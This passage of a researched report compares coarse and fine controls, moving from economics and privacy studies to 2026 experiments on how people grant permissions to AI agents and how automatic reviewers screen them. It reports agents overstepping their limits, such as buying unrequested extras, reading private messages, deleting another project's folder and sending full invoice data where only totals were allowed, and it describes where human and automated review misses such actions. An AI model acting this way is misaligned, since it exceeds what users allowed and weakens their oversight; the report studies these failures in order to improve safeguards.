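In *Coarse Matching*, McAfee examined how well two classes of service work. The value of serving a customer is what the electricity is worth to them multiplied by their chance of getting it, so the best arrangement gives the most reliable service to the customers who value it most. If both quantities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, assigning service at random gives an average value of 1/4, and matching it perfectly gives 1/3. Splitting customers and service into top and bottom halves and matching the halves gives 5/16, which is 75% of the possible improvement over random assignment. With normal (bell-shaped) distributions, two classes achieve about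 64% of it.

McAfee proved that two classes achieve at least half of the improvement if, for both distributions, F(x)/f(x) increases with x and (1 − F(x))/f(x) decreases. Here F(x) is the share of the population below x, and f(x) is the density at x, or how thickly the population is clustered there. The two conditions are common in economic theory and prevent the density from changing too sharply. Without them, the share of the improvement that two classes achieve can fall towards zero, which happens in one family of distributions as the values at both ends become more extreme. A single cut-off can separate the highest values from the middle, but then leaves the lowest values in the same class as the middle.

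Later work extended these results. Hoppe, Moldovanu and Ozdenoren (2008), in *Coarse Matching with Incomplete Information*, analysed two-class schemes when people's characteristics are private, including the revenue of the intermediary who runs the scheme. Shao (2016), in *Generalized coarse matching*, derived upper limits on the loss, proportional to 1/*n*², for a wider range of matching problems.

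### Why this doesn't rescue bundled permissions

In all of these results, one number describes each person, such as how much they value an item or a reliable power supply. A coarse scheme groups people with similar numbers, so it treats them almost as they would want. A bundled switch, however, groups people who want opposite things, such as those who want only calendar help and those who want only message help.

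Economists know that the single number is a simplification. Lahr and Niemeyer (2024) note that much of mechanism design relies on it for clean results, although people's private information often has several dimensions, such as when there are several different goods to allocate. Blumrosen and colleagues likewise note that a few messages are nearly enough to auction one item well, but auctioning many items in combination can take communication that grows exponentially with the number of items, even if the result only has to be approximately efficient.

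Some AI settings do have one dimension, such as the amount an assistant may spend without asking. Suppose users' ideal limits are spread evenly between $0 and $100. If the harm grows with the square of the distance between the ideal limit and the actual one, offering ten evenly spaced limits instead of a fixed limit of $50 cuts the average harm to a hundredth. If the harm is proportional to the distance, it cuts the average harm to a tenth. The larger reduction depends on small mismatches doing very little harm, but a short menu works fairly well in both cases.

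Designers sometimes combine several permissions into a single "access level" that adds one permission at each step. For the calendar and messages, the levels might be "off", "calendar only" and "both". With the same values of +2 and −1, this control is worth 1.75 and loses 12.5%, half the loss from a single switch. The remaining loss falls on users who want only message help.

With ten permissions, a scale that adds them one at a time in a fixed order has eleven levels and a loss of about 37%, not much below the 46% from a single switch. The loss approaches 50% as the number of permissions grows, even though each new permission also adds a level. This happens because moving down the scale removes only the permissions that come last in the order, and most people's unwanted permissions are scattered throughout it.

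A single scale works much better if people's wishes follow its order. For example, if everyone who would let an assistant read their messages would also let it read their calendar, the three levels can represent everyone's wishes.

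## Do people use finer controls accurately?

The calculations so far assume that people pick the best setting an interface offers, so they give the maximum benefit people could get from the interface. People who misjudge what they want, or leave half the form blank, get less. Studies of location sharing have mostly measured this maximum, while experiments on how students choose courses have measured how close people come to it.

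### The best possible rules for sharing a location

Around 2010, several phone apps let people share their location with friends but offered limited privacy settings. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied how much people would benefit from more detailed settings. Their week-long tracking study, mentioned earlier and published as *The impact of expressiveness on the effectiveness of privacy mechanisms for location-sharing* (2009), found a significant benefit. They then ran a three-week study of 27 people, which produced more than 7,500 hours of data. Participants said when and where they would have been comfortable sharing their location, and with which groups, such as friends and family, Facebook friends or the university community. In *When Are Users Comfortable Sharing Locations with Advertisers?* (2010), Kelley, Benisch and colleagues separately studied sharing with advertisers,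 also with 27 people.

For each person and each type of setting, the researchers themselves worked out the privacy rules that best matched that person's answers. One type might allow only rules about places, for example, while another might allow rules about both places and times.

They scored the rules by taking the time correctly shared, subtracting a penalty for time shared against the person's wishes, and dividing by the time the person was willing to share. They used larger penalties to represent more sensitive information. They added no extra penalty for wrongly withholding a location, because participants said they minded this relatively little. If someone never wanted to share with a group, the researchers counted the result as 100% accurate.

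An invented example shows how such a score works. A student is happy for classmates to see that she is on campus from 10 to 4 on Monday to Thursday and from 10 to noon on Friday, a total of 26 hours a week. On Friday she sees a doctor off campus from noon to 4, and on Tuesday evening she spends two hours at a support group on campus. She wants to keep both of these, and the rest of her week, private.

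| Type of setting | Best score, penalty of 1 per wrong hour | Best score, penalty of 20 per wrong hour |
|---|---|---|
| Share always or never | 0% | 0% |
| One time window for all weekdays | 85% | 38% |
| Chosen places | 92% | 0% |
| Chosen places within one time window | 100% | 100% |

With a penalty of 1, the best time window is 10 to 4. It correctly shares all 26 hours and wrongly reveals four, which gives (26 − 4)/26, or 85%. With a penalty of 20, the penalty for those four hours outweighs the benefit of sharing the 26, so the best window is 10 to noon, which shares only ten of the 26 hours but reveals nothing private. The place rule does even worse, because two hours at the support group are enough to make sharing nothing the best policy. A coarse setting can therefore lead people with sensitive information to share much less than they would like.

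The researchers also varied how much effort people would put into their settings, and therefore the maximum number of rules they would write. In the example, a second time rule just for Friday would raise the score for time rules to 100%, whatever the penalty.

In the three-week study, people's wishes depended on the time of day, the day of the week and the place. The researchers concluded that the settings in existing apps captured these wishes poorly, and suggested that this may be why the apps had failed to catch on. The conclusion about the settings follows from their data, but the explanation for the apps' failure is a guess, since people may have ignored them for many other reasons.

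These scores are probably too high, even as an upper limit, because the researchers fitted the rules to weeks that had already happened. People have to write their rules in advance, without knowing when the doctor will have a free appointment.

People's privacy settings can be too strict as well as too permissive. Other researchers questioned 35 people about location sharing as they went about their lives. When a disclosure went against someone's settings, it was just as likely that the settings had blocked sharing the person considered acceptable at the time as that the disclosure was unwelcome. Wilson, Cranshaw and colleagues, in *Privacy Manipulation and Acclimation in a Location Sharing Application*, note that even willing users often struggle to express their location preferences accurately, and they explore using a small number of ready-made profiles.

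Two interfaces can also offer the same options but present them differently. Both Android and iOS let users give an app their approximate location instead of their precise one. *Approximate vs Precise* (2026) explains that Android shows the two options side by side, whereas iOS puts a toggle in the corner. Counting the options gives the same result for both, but a user who overlooks the toggle doesn't benefit from it.

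### How Wharton students described the courses they wanted

The experiment with business students tested people's own reports. *Can Agents “Report Their Types”?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016), an earlier version of the paper on that experiment, explained why the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania needed such a test. Wharton was considering replacing an auction in which students bid points for courses. In the new system, students tell a computer what they want and receive almost equal budgets of points. The computer finds prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats, then buys each student the best schedule within their budget.

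To do this perfectly, the computer would need each student's ranking of every possible schedule, and there may be hundreds of millions. Students instead used the simpler form described earlier, entering a value for each course and adjustments for pairs. For example, a student who values two accounting courses at 90 and 70, but wants only one of them, can enter an adjustment of −70 for taking both. The pair is then worth 90, the same as the better course alone. The Wharton committee that oversaw the project felt that any further options would make the form too complicated. A tool also showed students their ten highest-ranked schedules, based on their current answers, so that they could spot mistakes.

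In the experiment, 132 students used both systems to choose from 25 real courses. They had ten minutes to describe their preferences to the new system. On average, they gave a value to 12.45 of the 25 courses and adjusted 1.08 of the 300 possible pairs. The median student made no adjustments.

The instructions recommended valuing at least 12 courses, enough to fill a schedule of five, and any course left blank counted as zero, so these numbers don't show that students left out half of what they wanted. The lack of adjustments is harder to interpret. Students may rarely have cared about particular pairs, or they may have cared but found it too much work to say so. Designers face the same uncertainty when hardly anyone uses an advanced setting.

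To check the reports, Budish and Kessler showed each student up to 19 pairs of schedules and asked which they preferred. They assumed that people can choose fairly reliably between two particular schedules, even if they struggle to describe their preferences in general. Some pairs contained the student's schedules from the two systems, and others contained the student's own schedule and a classmate's. A third kind contained the schedule the student got and the one they would have got with a budget 10% or 30% larger or smaller. This last kind tests whether the reports are precise enough to distinguish between schedules that the student might realistically receive.

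The choices contradicted the reports in 15.6% of 1,661 comparisons, and about three-quarters of the students contradicted their report at least once. Large mistakes were less common. Choices contradicted the report 25.8% of the time when the reported values of the two schedules were within 10% of each other, but only 7.4% of the time when they differed by more than 50%. Students said they "strongly" preferred the schedule with the lower reported value in just 3.5% of all comparisons.

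Some of these contradictions probably come from the comparisons rather than the reports. The 115 students who received different schedules from the two systems compared them twice, at the start and at the end, and 17 gave inconsistent answers. Students couldn't say that they liked the two schedules equally, and their answers had no real consequences, so some may not have thought very hard.

### Order and amount

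Budish and Kessler distinguished between ordinal information, the order in which a student ranks the courses, and cardinal information, how much more the student values one course than another. Suppose a student reports values of 100, 80, 70 and 40 for four courses. The order alone shows that the first two courses together are better than the last two, but not whether the first and fourth together are better than the second and third. The reported values total 140 for the first and fourth and 150 for the second and third, so the second and third appear better. But if the student should have given the fourth course 60 instead of 40, the first and fourth are better.

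Students made more mistakes with this second kind of information. A contradiction was about 16 percentage points more likely in the 369 comparisons that Budish and Kessler classed as cardinal, after allowing for the difference in the schedules' total reported values. This is a large effect because the typical rate is around 14%.

They also tested for wishes that the form couldn't express. In 241 comparisons, the schedule with the lower reported value had what they called an "elegant" feature, a quality of the timetable as a whole. Contradictions were about six percentage points more likely in these cases, but the evidence for this effect was weak, and weaker still when they allowed for cardinal comparisons. Reporting errors therefore seem to have done more harm in this experiment than the coarseness of the form. But the test covered only certain features of a timetable, and students may have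 had other wishes that it didn't cover.

A user setting an AI's priorities with a slider may know that they care more about accuracy than speed, but have no clear idea whether that means 80 out of 100 or 60. The slider records a number either way. If the AI later has to trade accuracy against both speed and cost, its decision may depend on a number the user more or less made up.

### What the mistakes cost, and why Wharton adopted the system anyway

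Budish and Kessler measured the harm by comparing the two systems twice, first taking the students' reports at face value and then using their direct choices between schedules. They also counted cases of envy, where a student preferred a classmate's schedule to their own.

| Measure | Students better off under the new system | Students better off under the auction |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred schedule, according to reports | 79 | 35 |
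| Preferred schedule, according to direct choices | 56 | 42 |
| Less envy, according to reports | 35 | 4 |
| Less envy, according to direct choices | 40 | 23 |

The other students had identical schedules, no consistent preference, or the same amount of envy under both systems. Taken at face value, the reports suggest that the new system was better for more than twice as many students as the auction was, but the direct choices show a much smaller advantage.

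Part of this gap is expected, because the new system searches for the schedule with the highest reported value. If a student has overvalued a schedule by mistake, the system is more likely to choose it. Similarly, an AI that searches for the action that best fits a person's stated preferences will favour actions the person has rated too highly, so judging its success by those same ratings will make it look better than it is.

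Wharton still adopted the new system, because it only had to do better than the auction. It did better on every main measure. The reduction in envy was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the individual preference for the new schedules could plausibly have been chance (p = 0.094). In six of the eight sessions, more students preferred their new schedule than preferred their auction schedule, and the other two sessions were ties.

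The auction had serious faults of its own. A student who narrowly lost a bidding contest could graduate with a large budget of unspent points, which were worthless outside the auction. The new system also asked students only to describe what they wanted, since they were unlikely to gain by misreporting it.

Wharton introduced the new system in autumn 2013. The share of students who called course allocation effective or very effective rose from 24% in the auction's final year to 53% in the new system's first year. The share who thought it allowed a fair allocation rose from 28% to 65%. These figures compare different years, so other changes may have contributed. Budish also later acquired a financial stake in the software, when Wharton turned it into a company. In the experiment, the only drawback students reported was that the new system was something of a "black box".

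Budish and Kessler suggested that training, or more than ten minutes to fill in the form, might reduce the students' errors and bring the results closer to what such reports could achieve. Other researchers have used AI to help people make these reports.

### Simpler forms and single choices

In *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, Hakimov and Khanna (2025) tested whether people make fewer mistakes on a shorter form than on a long one, in an experiment with 810 students at Wuhan University. In each round, 27 students competed for 27 places on university programmes. Each programme combined one of three universities, one of three subjects and one of three tuition levels.

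The experimenters gave each student a formula for scoring the programmes and an on-screen calculator, and paid students more for a place that scored higher. They therefore knew the right answer and could see every mistake. Budish and Kessler had rejected this method because it tests how well people translate one artificial format into another, not how well they describe their own wishes. Their experiment complements this one because it used people's real wishes, although nobody could observe those wishes to check the answers against them.

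The formulas had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the university always mattered more than the subject, which always mattered more than tuition. In the second, all three had similar weight, so students had to trade them off. In the third, the importance of tuition also depended on the university.

Places went to students in order of their exam marks, and each student received the remaining programme they had ranked highest. One group ranked all 27 programmes. Two other groups ranked three universities, three subjects and three tuition levels in separate lists. For one of these groups, the computer combined the lists by always putting university first, then subject, then tuition. Most Chinese provinces use a similar structure for real college applications. The other group could also give university, subject and tuition each a weight. A fourth group submitted no list, and students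 picked a programme when their turn came. The last group ranked all 27 programmes but didn't compete for places, and the experimenters paid them only for accuracy.

The table shows how often students picked, or would have received, the best programme still available to them.

| Format | Easiest formula | Trade-offs | Trade-offs that interact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three short lists, fixed priorities | 65% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
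| Three short lists with weights | 58% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Full ranking | 64% | 50% | 54% | 56% |
| Full ranking, paid for accuracy only | 92% | 68% | 70% | 77% |
| One choice at the student's turn | 92% | 86% | 75% | 84% |

The short lists did worse overall than the full ranking. With the harder formulas, this was partly because the lists couldn't express every ranking, so even a perfect user would have made some mistakes. The fixed-priority lists could match the easiest formula exactly, but students who used them still did no better than those who ranked everything, even though they had to order only nine items instead of 27. The difference between 65% and 64% is not statistically significant.

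Students in the accuracy-only group faced the same long list and got 92% right with the easiest formula, which suggests that the list's length was not the main problem in that case. A shorter form doesn't correct the problem that Hakimov and Khanna identify. They conclude that many of the competing students misunderstood their incentives and tried to outwit the system, although an honest ranking was always their best strategy.

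People who configure their own assistant are not competing with anyone, so the accuracy-only group is the closer comparison for them. But everyone in the experiment who used the short lists was competing for places, so short lists might still help a person who is only trying to tell an AI what they want.

The short lists also look less harmful when judged by how much money students lost. Each step down a student's true ranking cost only 5 yuan out of a top payment of 160. With the trade-off formula, total payments were 9.3% lower than with honest reports when students gave full rankings, and 8.0% lower when they used the fixed-priority lists. Students using the short lists missed their best programme more often, but on average their mistakes cost no more. With the hardest formula, the loss was smaller under full rankings, at 13.1%, than under the fixed-priority lists, at 16.2%.

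Picking one programme at a time worked best, with an average loss of only 1.9%. Students have no ranking to manipulate, so it is more obvious that honesty is the best strategy. Better incentives can't be the whole explanation, though, because this method also did better overall than the accuracy-only ranking. Most students also chose from a shorter menu, because others had already taken some of the places. When more than 25 programmes were left, students' picks were less accurate than the top of the accuracy-only group's lists.

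This format removed the need to plan for situations that never arose, without restricting which programme a student could choose. An approval prompt from an AI agent has a similar advantage over a standing rule, because the user decides about one actual case. The comparison is imperfect because the students chose once in each allocation, whereas an agent may ask many times during one task.

### When errors cancel the benefit

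The value people lose in practice is the expressiveness loss plus the loss from their reporting errors. The location studies measured the first, and the Wharton experiment mostly measured the second. A full ranking of programmes has no expressiveness loss because it allows any order. Students still made many errors with it, even when the experimenters paid them only for accuracy.

In the calendar-and-messages example, where each permission was worth +2 or −1, separate switches were worth 2 on average and a single switch 1.5. Suppose people set each separate switch wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the permission is worth to them. A mistake loses 2 if it withholds a welcome permission and 1 if it grants an unwelcome one, or 1.5 on average. Two switches are then worth 2 − 3*e* on average. If people never make mistakes with the single switch, it is the better choice when *e* is above one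 in six.

People can also misread a single switch, and that mistake affects both permissions. It reduces the switch's value by 4 for people who want both permissions, 1 for those who want only one, and 2 for those who want neither, an average of 2. With the same error rate *e*, the single switch is worth 1.5 − 2*e*, so separate switches are better at any error rate below one half. Accuracy is therefore a reason to keep a bundle only if people make considerably fewer mistakes with it. Being shorter doesn't guarantee that, as we saw with the three short lists.

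When a single switch bundles more settings, separate switches can be better even if people make more errors with them. Ten separate switches are worth 10 − 15*e*, where *e* is the share people set wrongly, compared with 5.37 for a single switch that everyone sets correctly. The separate switches are better if *e* is below about 31%. This assumes people are as careful with the tenth switch as with the first, and a long page of settings may well make them less careful.

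The 15.6% contradiction rate at Wharton can't replace *e* in these formulas, because it describes choices between whole schedules. In the formulas, people make mistakes equally often however much is at stake, but the Wharton students contradicted themselves more often when two schedules were close in value. If people are also more likely to set a switch wrongly when they hardly care about the permission, their mistakes do less harm than the formulas suggest, and separate switches remain worthwhile at higher error rates.

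## What happens when people set permissions for AI agents?

People who set permissions for an AI agent don't know in advance what it will try to do. They can judge each action as it comes up or write standing rules that may not fit. Several studies from 2026 tested how well people do this, and others looked at what software developers do when an agent asks for approval throughout the day.

### Constant prompts or a model that decides

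Alongside the 21 research proposals, Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These were the Claude chatbot, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which operates a web browser), and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. Where a product allowed it, they granted a few permissions, gave the agent tasks such as drafting an email, and then tried to revoke them.

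Most of the products frequently asked users for approval. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give it in advance. Agent mode, however, had no permission settings for its browser, so ChatGPT could open Gmail there without the approval it needed in chat mode.

When the products didn't ask the user, they often left the decision to a second AI model. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, though a user would expect it to ask, and its log marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times. "Needs approval" therefore covered two policies, "ask me" and "ask me if a model thinks you should". No setting made Claude always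 ask, and users could only avoid the automatic review by blocking the tool. Codex disclosed its automatic review more clearly and left it off by default. But the review applied to every tool in a session, so users couldn't have the model review one tool's requests while they reviewed another's themselves.

Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from the outside, and the products change quickly. Automatic review has since become more common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and an October update extended this default to most Claude apps. Users can still switch to another mode.

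The research proposals reduce the number of prompts in other ways, such as predicting what the user would allow. But only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users revise or revoke a permission later, while most of the commercial products do.

### Four standing rules for a simulated day

Standing rules might let users avoid both the prompts and the hidden reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them with people who don't work in software. The experiment measured *overreach*, where an agent does something beyond the task its user gave it.

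The 113 participants, all living in the United States, each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day. It dealt with their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and tidied up their travel plans. Of the 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. Seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

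Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied each action. In the second, 44 people had an automatic reviewer. A model had judged the 18 actions beforehand, and it let eight run and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. In the third, 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Prompts described actions in the same plain language in all three designs.

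| Average result | Approving each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Runtime prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules saved people about seven prompts but blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automatic review was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all of the necessary actions in every design, so the stricter designs didn't block more overreach just by blocking everything.

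The rules saved little time on the first day, and the difference could be due to chance. People spent about 31 seconds writing their rules and 98 seconds answering prompts. On a second, similar day the rules would already exist, so Yan expects the saving to grow with use.

### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories.

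The 35 people each faced seven overreach actions, for a total of 245. "Never" rules blocked 31, and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to a prompt, and people approved 133 of those (66.8%). People who had no rules and decided on each action separately let through only 40.3%. The gap appeared for all seven actions.

| Overreach action | Approved, no rules | Approved, automatic review | Approved after an "ask" rule |
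|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

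The last column leaves out people who chose "never". They would probably have refused, so the remaining people look more permissive than the whole group. This omission can't explain the main result, because 60.4% of the overreach still went ahead when we count all 35 people and all their rules. If those 35 had answered their prompts as strictly as the people without rules did, the standing rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly the same share as approving each action.

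We can't tell from the experiment why they were less strict. They don't seem to have been rushing, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for people who approved everything by hand. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already dealt with the dangerous cases and treat the remaining prompts as a formality. Results from the automatic-review group support this guess a little. People in that group were spared most of the harmless prompts, yet they approved slightly more overreach than people who saw every action.

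### Was "ask" a response to coarse categories?

The four categories were coarse controls. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride, which the task required, and the lounge pass, which nobody had asked for. A participant who wanted the ride but not the pass couldn't express this with "allow" or "never". Only "ask" let them approve one and refuse the other.

Yan's data let us estimate how often this mattered. Before the simulated day, participants answered two questions about each category, such as whether the assistant should pay a small necessary fee and whether it should buy an optional extra. They could answer that it should go ahead, ask first or never do it. In 66 of the 140 cases, participants answered the two questions differently, and in 53 of those 66 they chose "ask" as the rule for the category. They may well have done so because the category was too broad.

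But in another 52 cases people answered "ask first" to both questions, and 51 of those also became "ask" rules. Splitting the category might not have changed these. So coarseness could account for roughly half of the "ask" rules, although two questions per category provide limited evidence. People hesitated to turn even firm views into rules. In 22 cases they answered "go ahead" twice or "never" twice, and only half of those became the matching rule.

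Private information is the clearest case. Both of the assistant's attempts to read private data were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they couldn't have known that the day would include no good reason to read their messages, but most of them then approved the reading.

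"Never" rules had a cost in the other categories, where they blocked 11 necessary actions in total.

### How far to trust the result

Participants had no real money or data at stake, and the study, including the questionnaires, took them about 11 minutes on average. Yan also compared three complete designs that differed in several ways at once, so Yan can't tell which feature made the difference. People with standing rules decided earlier than the others and chose rules for categories instead of individual actions, and some actions ran without their involvement.

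Yan also assigned only the first participants at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone because it was too small. This could have biased the comparison if the later recruits were more permissive. However, among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approving each action was larger, at 25.0 points, though only 16 of them had written rules.

A more serious problem is that Yan defined overreach by the task and not by what the person wanted. Nearly everybody approved the call to the airport, so it is hard to call that a failure of protection. The result holds without the airport call, with people approving 32% of overreach when they had no rules and 61% after an "ask" rule. But those approvals may also include actions that people were happy to have, such as buying $12 travel insurance.

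Yan also compared the outcomes with the answers participants had given before the day began. The two matched in about 75% of cases when people approved each action and 74% with automatic review. The rate with standing rules was about three points lower than with automatic review, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people with standing rules let through much more that the task didn't call for, but there is no clear evidence that they got less of what they had said they wanted.

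Those earlier answers are also an imperfect guide. In 56 cases, a participant said "never" about an example, chose "ask" for the category, and then received a prompt about the same kind of action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. The record doesn't show whether they changed their minds after seeing the details or clicked without thinking.

Participants in all three designs said they felt in control, with no reliable difference between the designs. A designer could not have learned from a high satisfaction score that one of them let through 20 points more overreach.

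### Narrower permissions

If people avoid firm rules partly because the categories are too broad, they should set them more often when each rule covers less. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested this with 16 people who use AI agents. The usual prompt offered "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow". "Always Allow" covered everything the tool could do, so a file-search tool could search the whole computer. In the new version, people could limit "Always Allow" to one area, such as a folder, and the system asked again if the agent went outside it.

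Each participant did three tasks with each version. They chose "Always Allow" for 46.3% of decisions when it covered a narrow area and 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. With the narrow permissions, 41.9% of the agent's actions needed no new prompt because they fell within an area the person had already approved.

This is some evidence that people are willing to decide in advance when they can limit the scope of the decision. The study was small, and Li and colleagues built the system they were testing. Their participants also made these choices while looking at a specific request, whereas Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any of the actions.

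The participants seem to have been more careful in the experiment than in everyday use. Beforehand, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Yet in the experiment they rarely chose "Always Allow" when it covered a whole tool. People may take more care when they know researchers are watching.

### Approval fatigue

Nobody in Yan's experiment answered more than 18 prompts. A coding agent can produce hundreds in one session, and people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called *approval fatigue*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Blanket approval, often because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything, contributed to 80. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear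 what the command would do to the user's files.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests.

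Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude presents for a piece of work, which users reject 39% of the time. The company takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, because it describes a whole approach, while a prompt usually asks about one routine command. Rejecting a plan may also just be how a user asks for changes. People could read both with equal care and still reject far more plans.

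By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets Claude run some kind of shell command without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules for running a programming language, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any command that starts with "python". A Python program can delete files or upload them somewhere, so in practice such a rule allows nearly everything. Approving a single script can have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

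Few of these users probably meant to allow everything. A developer who has approved the same test script 30 times wants the prompts about that script to stop, and the broad rule stops them. Claude Code also accepts narrower rules, such as one for a code formatter, so the interface can sometimes express what the developer wants. But the broad rule is less work because it also covers later scripts. The settings file then records permission to do almost anything, even though the developer wanted something narrower.

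Anthropic's auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, and restores it when the user leaves that mode. This is probably closer to what most of these users want. But Anthropic is overriding a written instruction because it believes the user didn't mean it, and a few users presumably did.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

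### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Anthropic also ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with Claude Code. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. When Anthropic gave the same commands to the automatic reviewer, it blocked 937 (89%).

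The reviewer and the testers made very different mistakes. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that the reviewer had let through. Neither blocked the other 110. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who could lose a month's work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The reviewer described in the company's March article blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, which partly addresses this concern.

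Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The programmer Simon Willison, who often writes about the security of coding agents, accepted that automatic review is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the automatic reviewer would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

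The reviewer did a little worse on real cases. In a test reported in the March article, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

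A reviewer that looks for danger can also miss actions that are harmless in general but that this user hasn't allowed. Li and colleagues collected 50 real work sessions from six developers and found 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had approved earlier. When they replayed the sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, in the version available by May 2026, it blocked six of the 291. In one session, auto mode let an agent working on one project delete a folder belonging to another, because the deletion counted as an ordinary file operation. The low figure shows that auto mode was mostly applying its maker's idea of danger rather than the user's own limits. The developers might have approved many of the 291 actions if asked, so the 285 that auto mode allowed weren't necessarily all failures.

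### What the prompt shows

People may also miss dangerous requests because approval prompts often give them too little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to check some invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Later the agent asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks fine. But several steps earlier the agent copied the full invoice data into that file, and the permission prompt doesn't show this.

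In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 permission requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%. When it added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, they approved 32.5%. The fourth prompt contained the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in one place, for example that the attachment came from the full invoice data. People approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests with this prompt, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance.

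The better prompts took more time. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the stated consequence. People also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests with the stated consequence (85.8%) than with the short description (91.7%). The groups had only 20 people each, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Spending half a minute on each prompt is reasonable for 12 prompts, but few people would do it 200 times a day.

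The three experiments give very different pictures of how well people review an agent's requests.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving each action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic, tester study | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

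We can't compare the percentages directly because the experiments used different tasks, and a "bad" request ranged from an unrequested lounge pass to a destructive command. But the refusal rate for bad requests was highest when they were common and the prompts used plain language, and lowest when a single bad request appeared among routine technical ones. Real work with a coding agent is more like the last case, so the other two experiments probably overstate how well human review works in practice.

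### How developers say they decide

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

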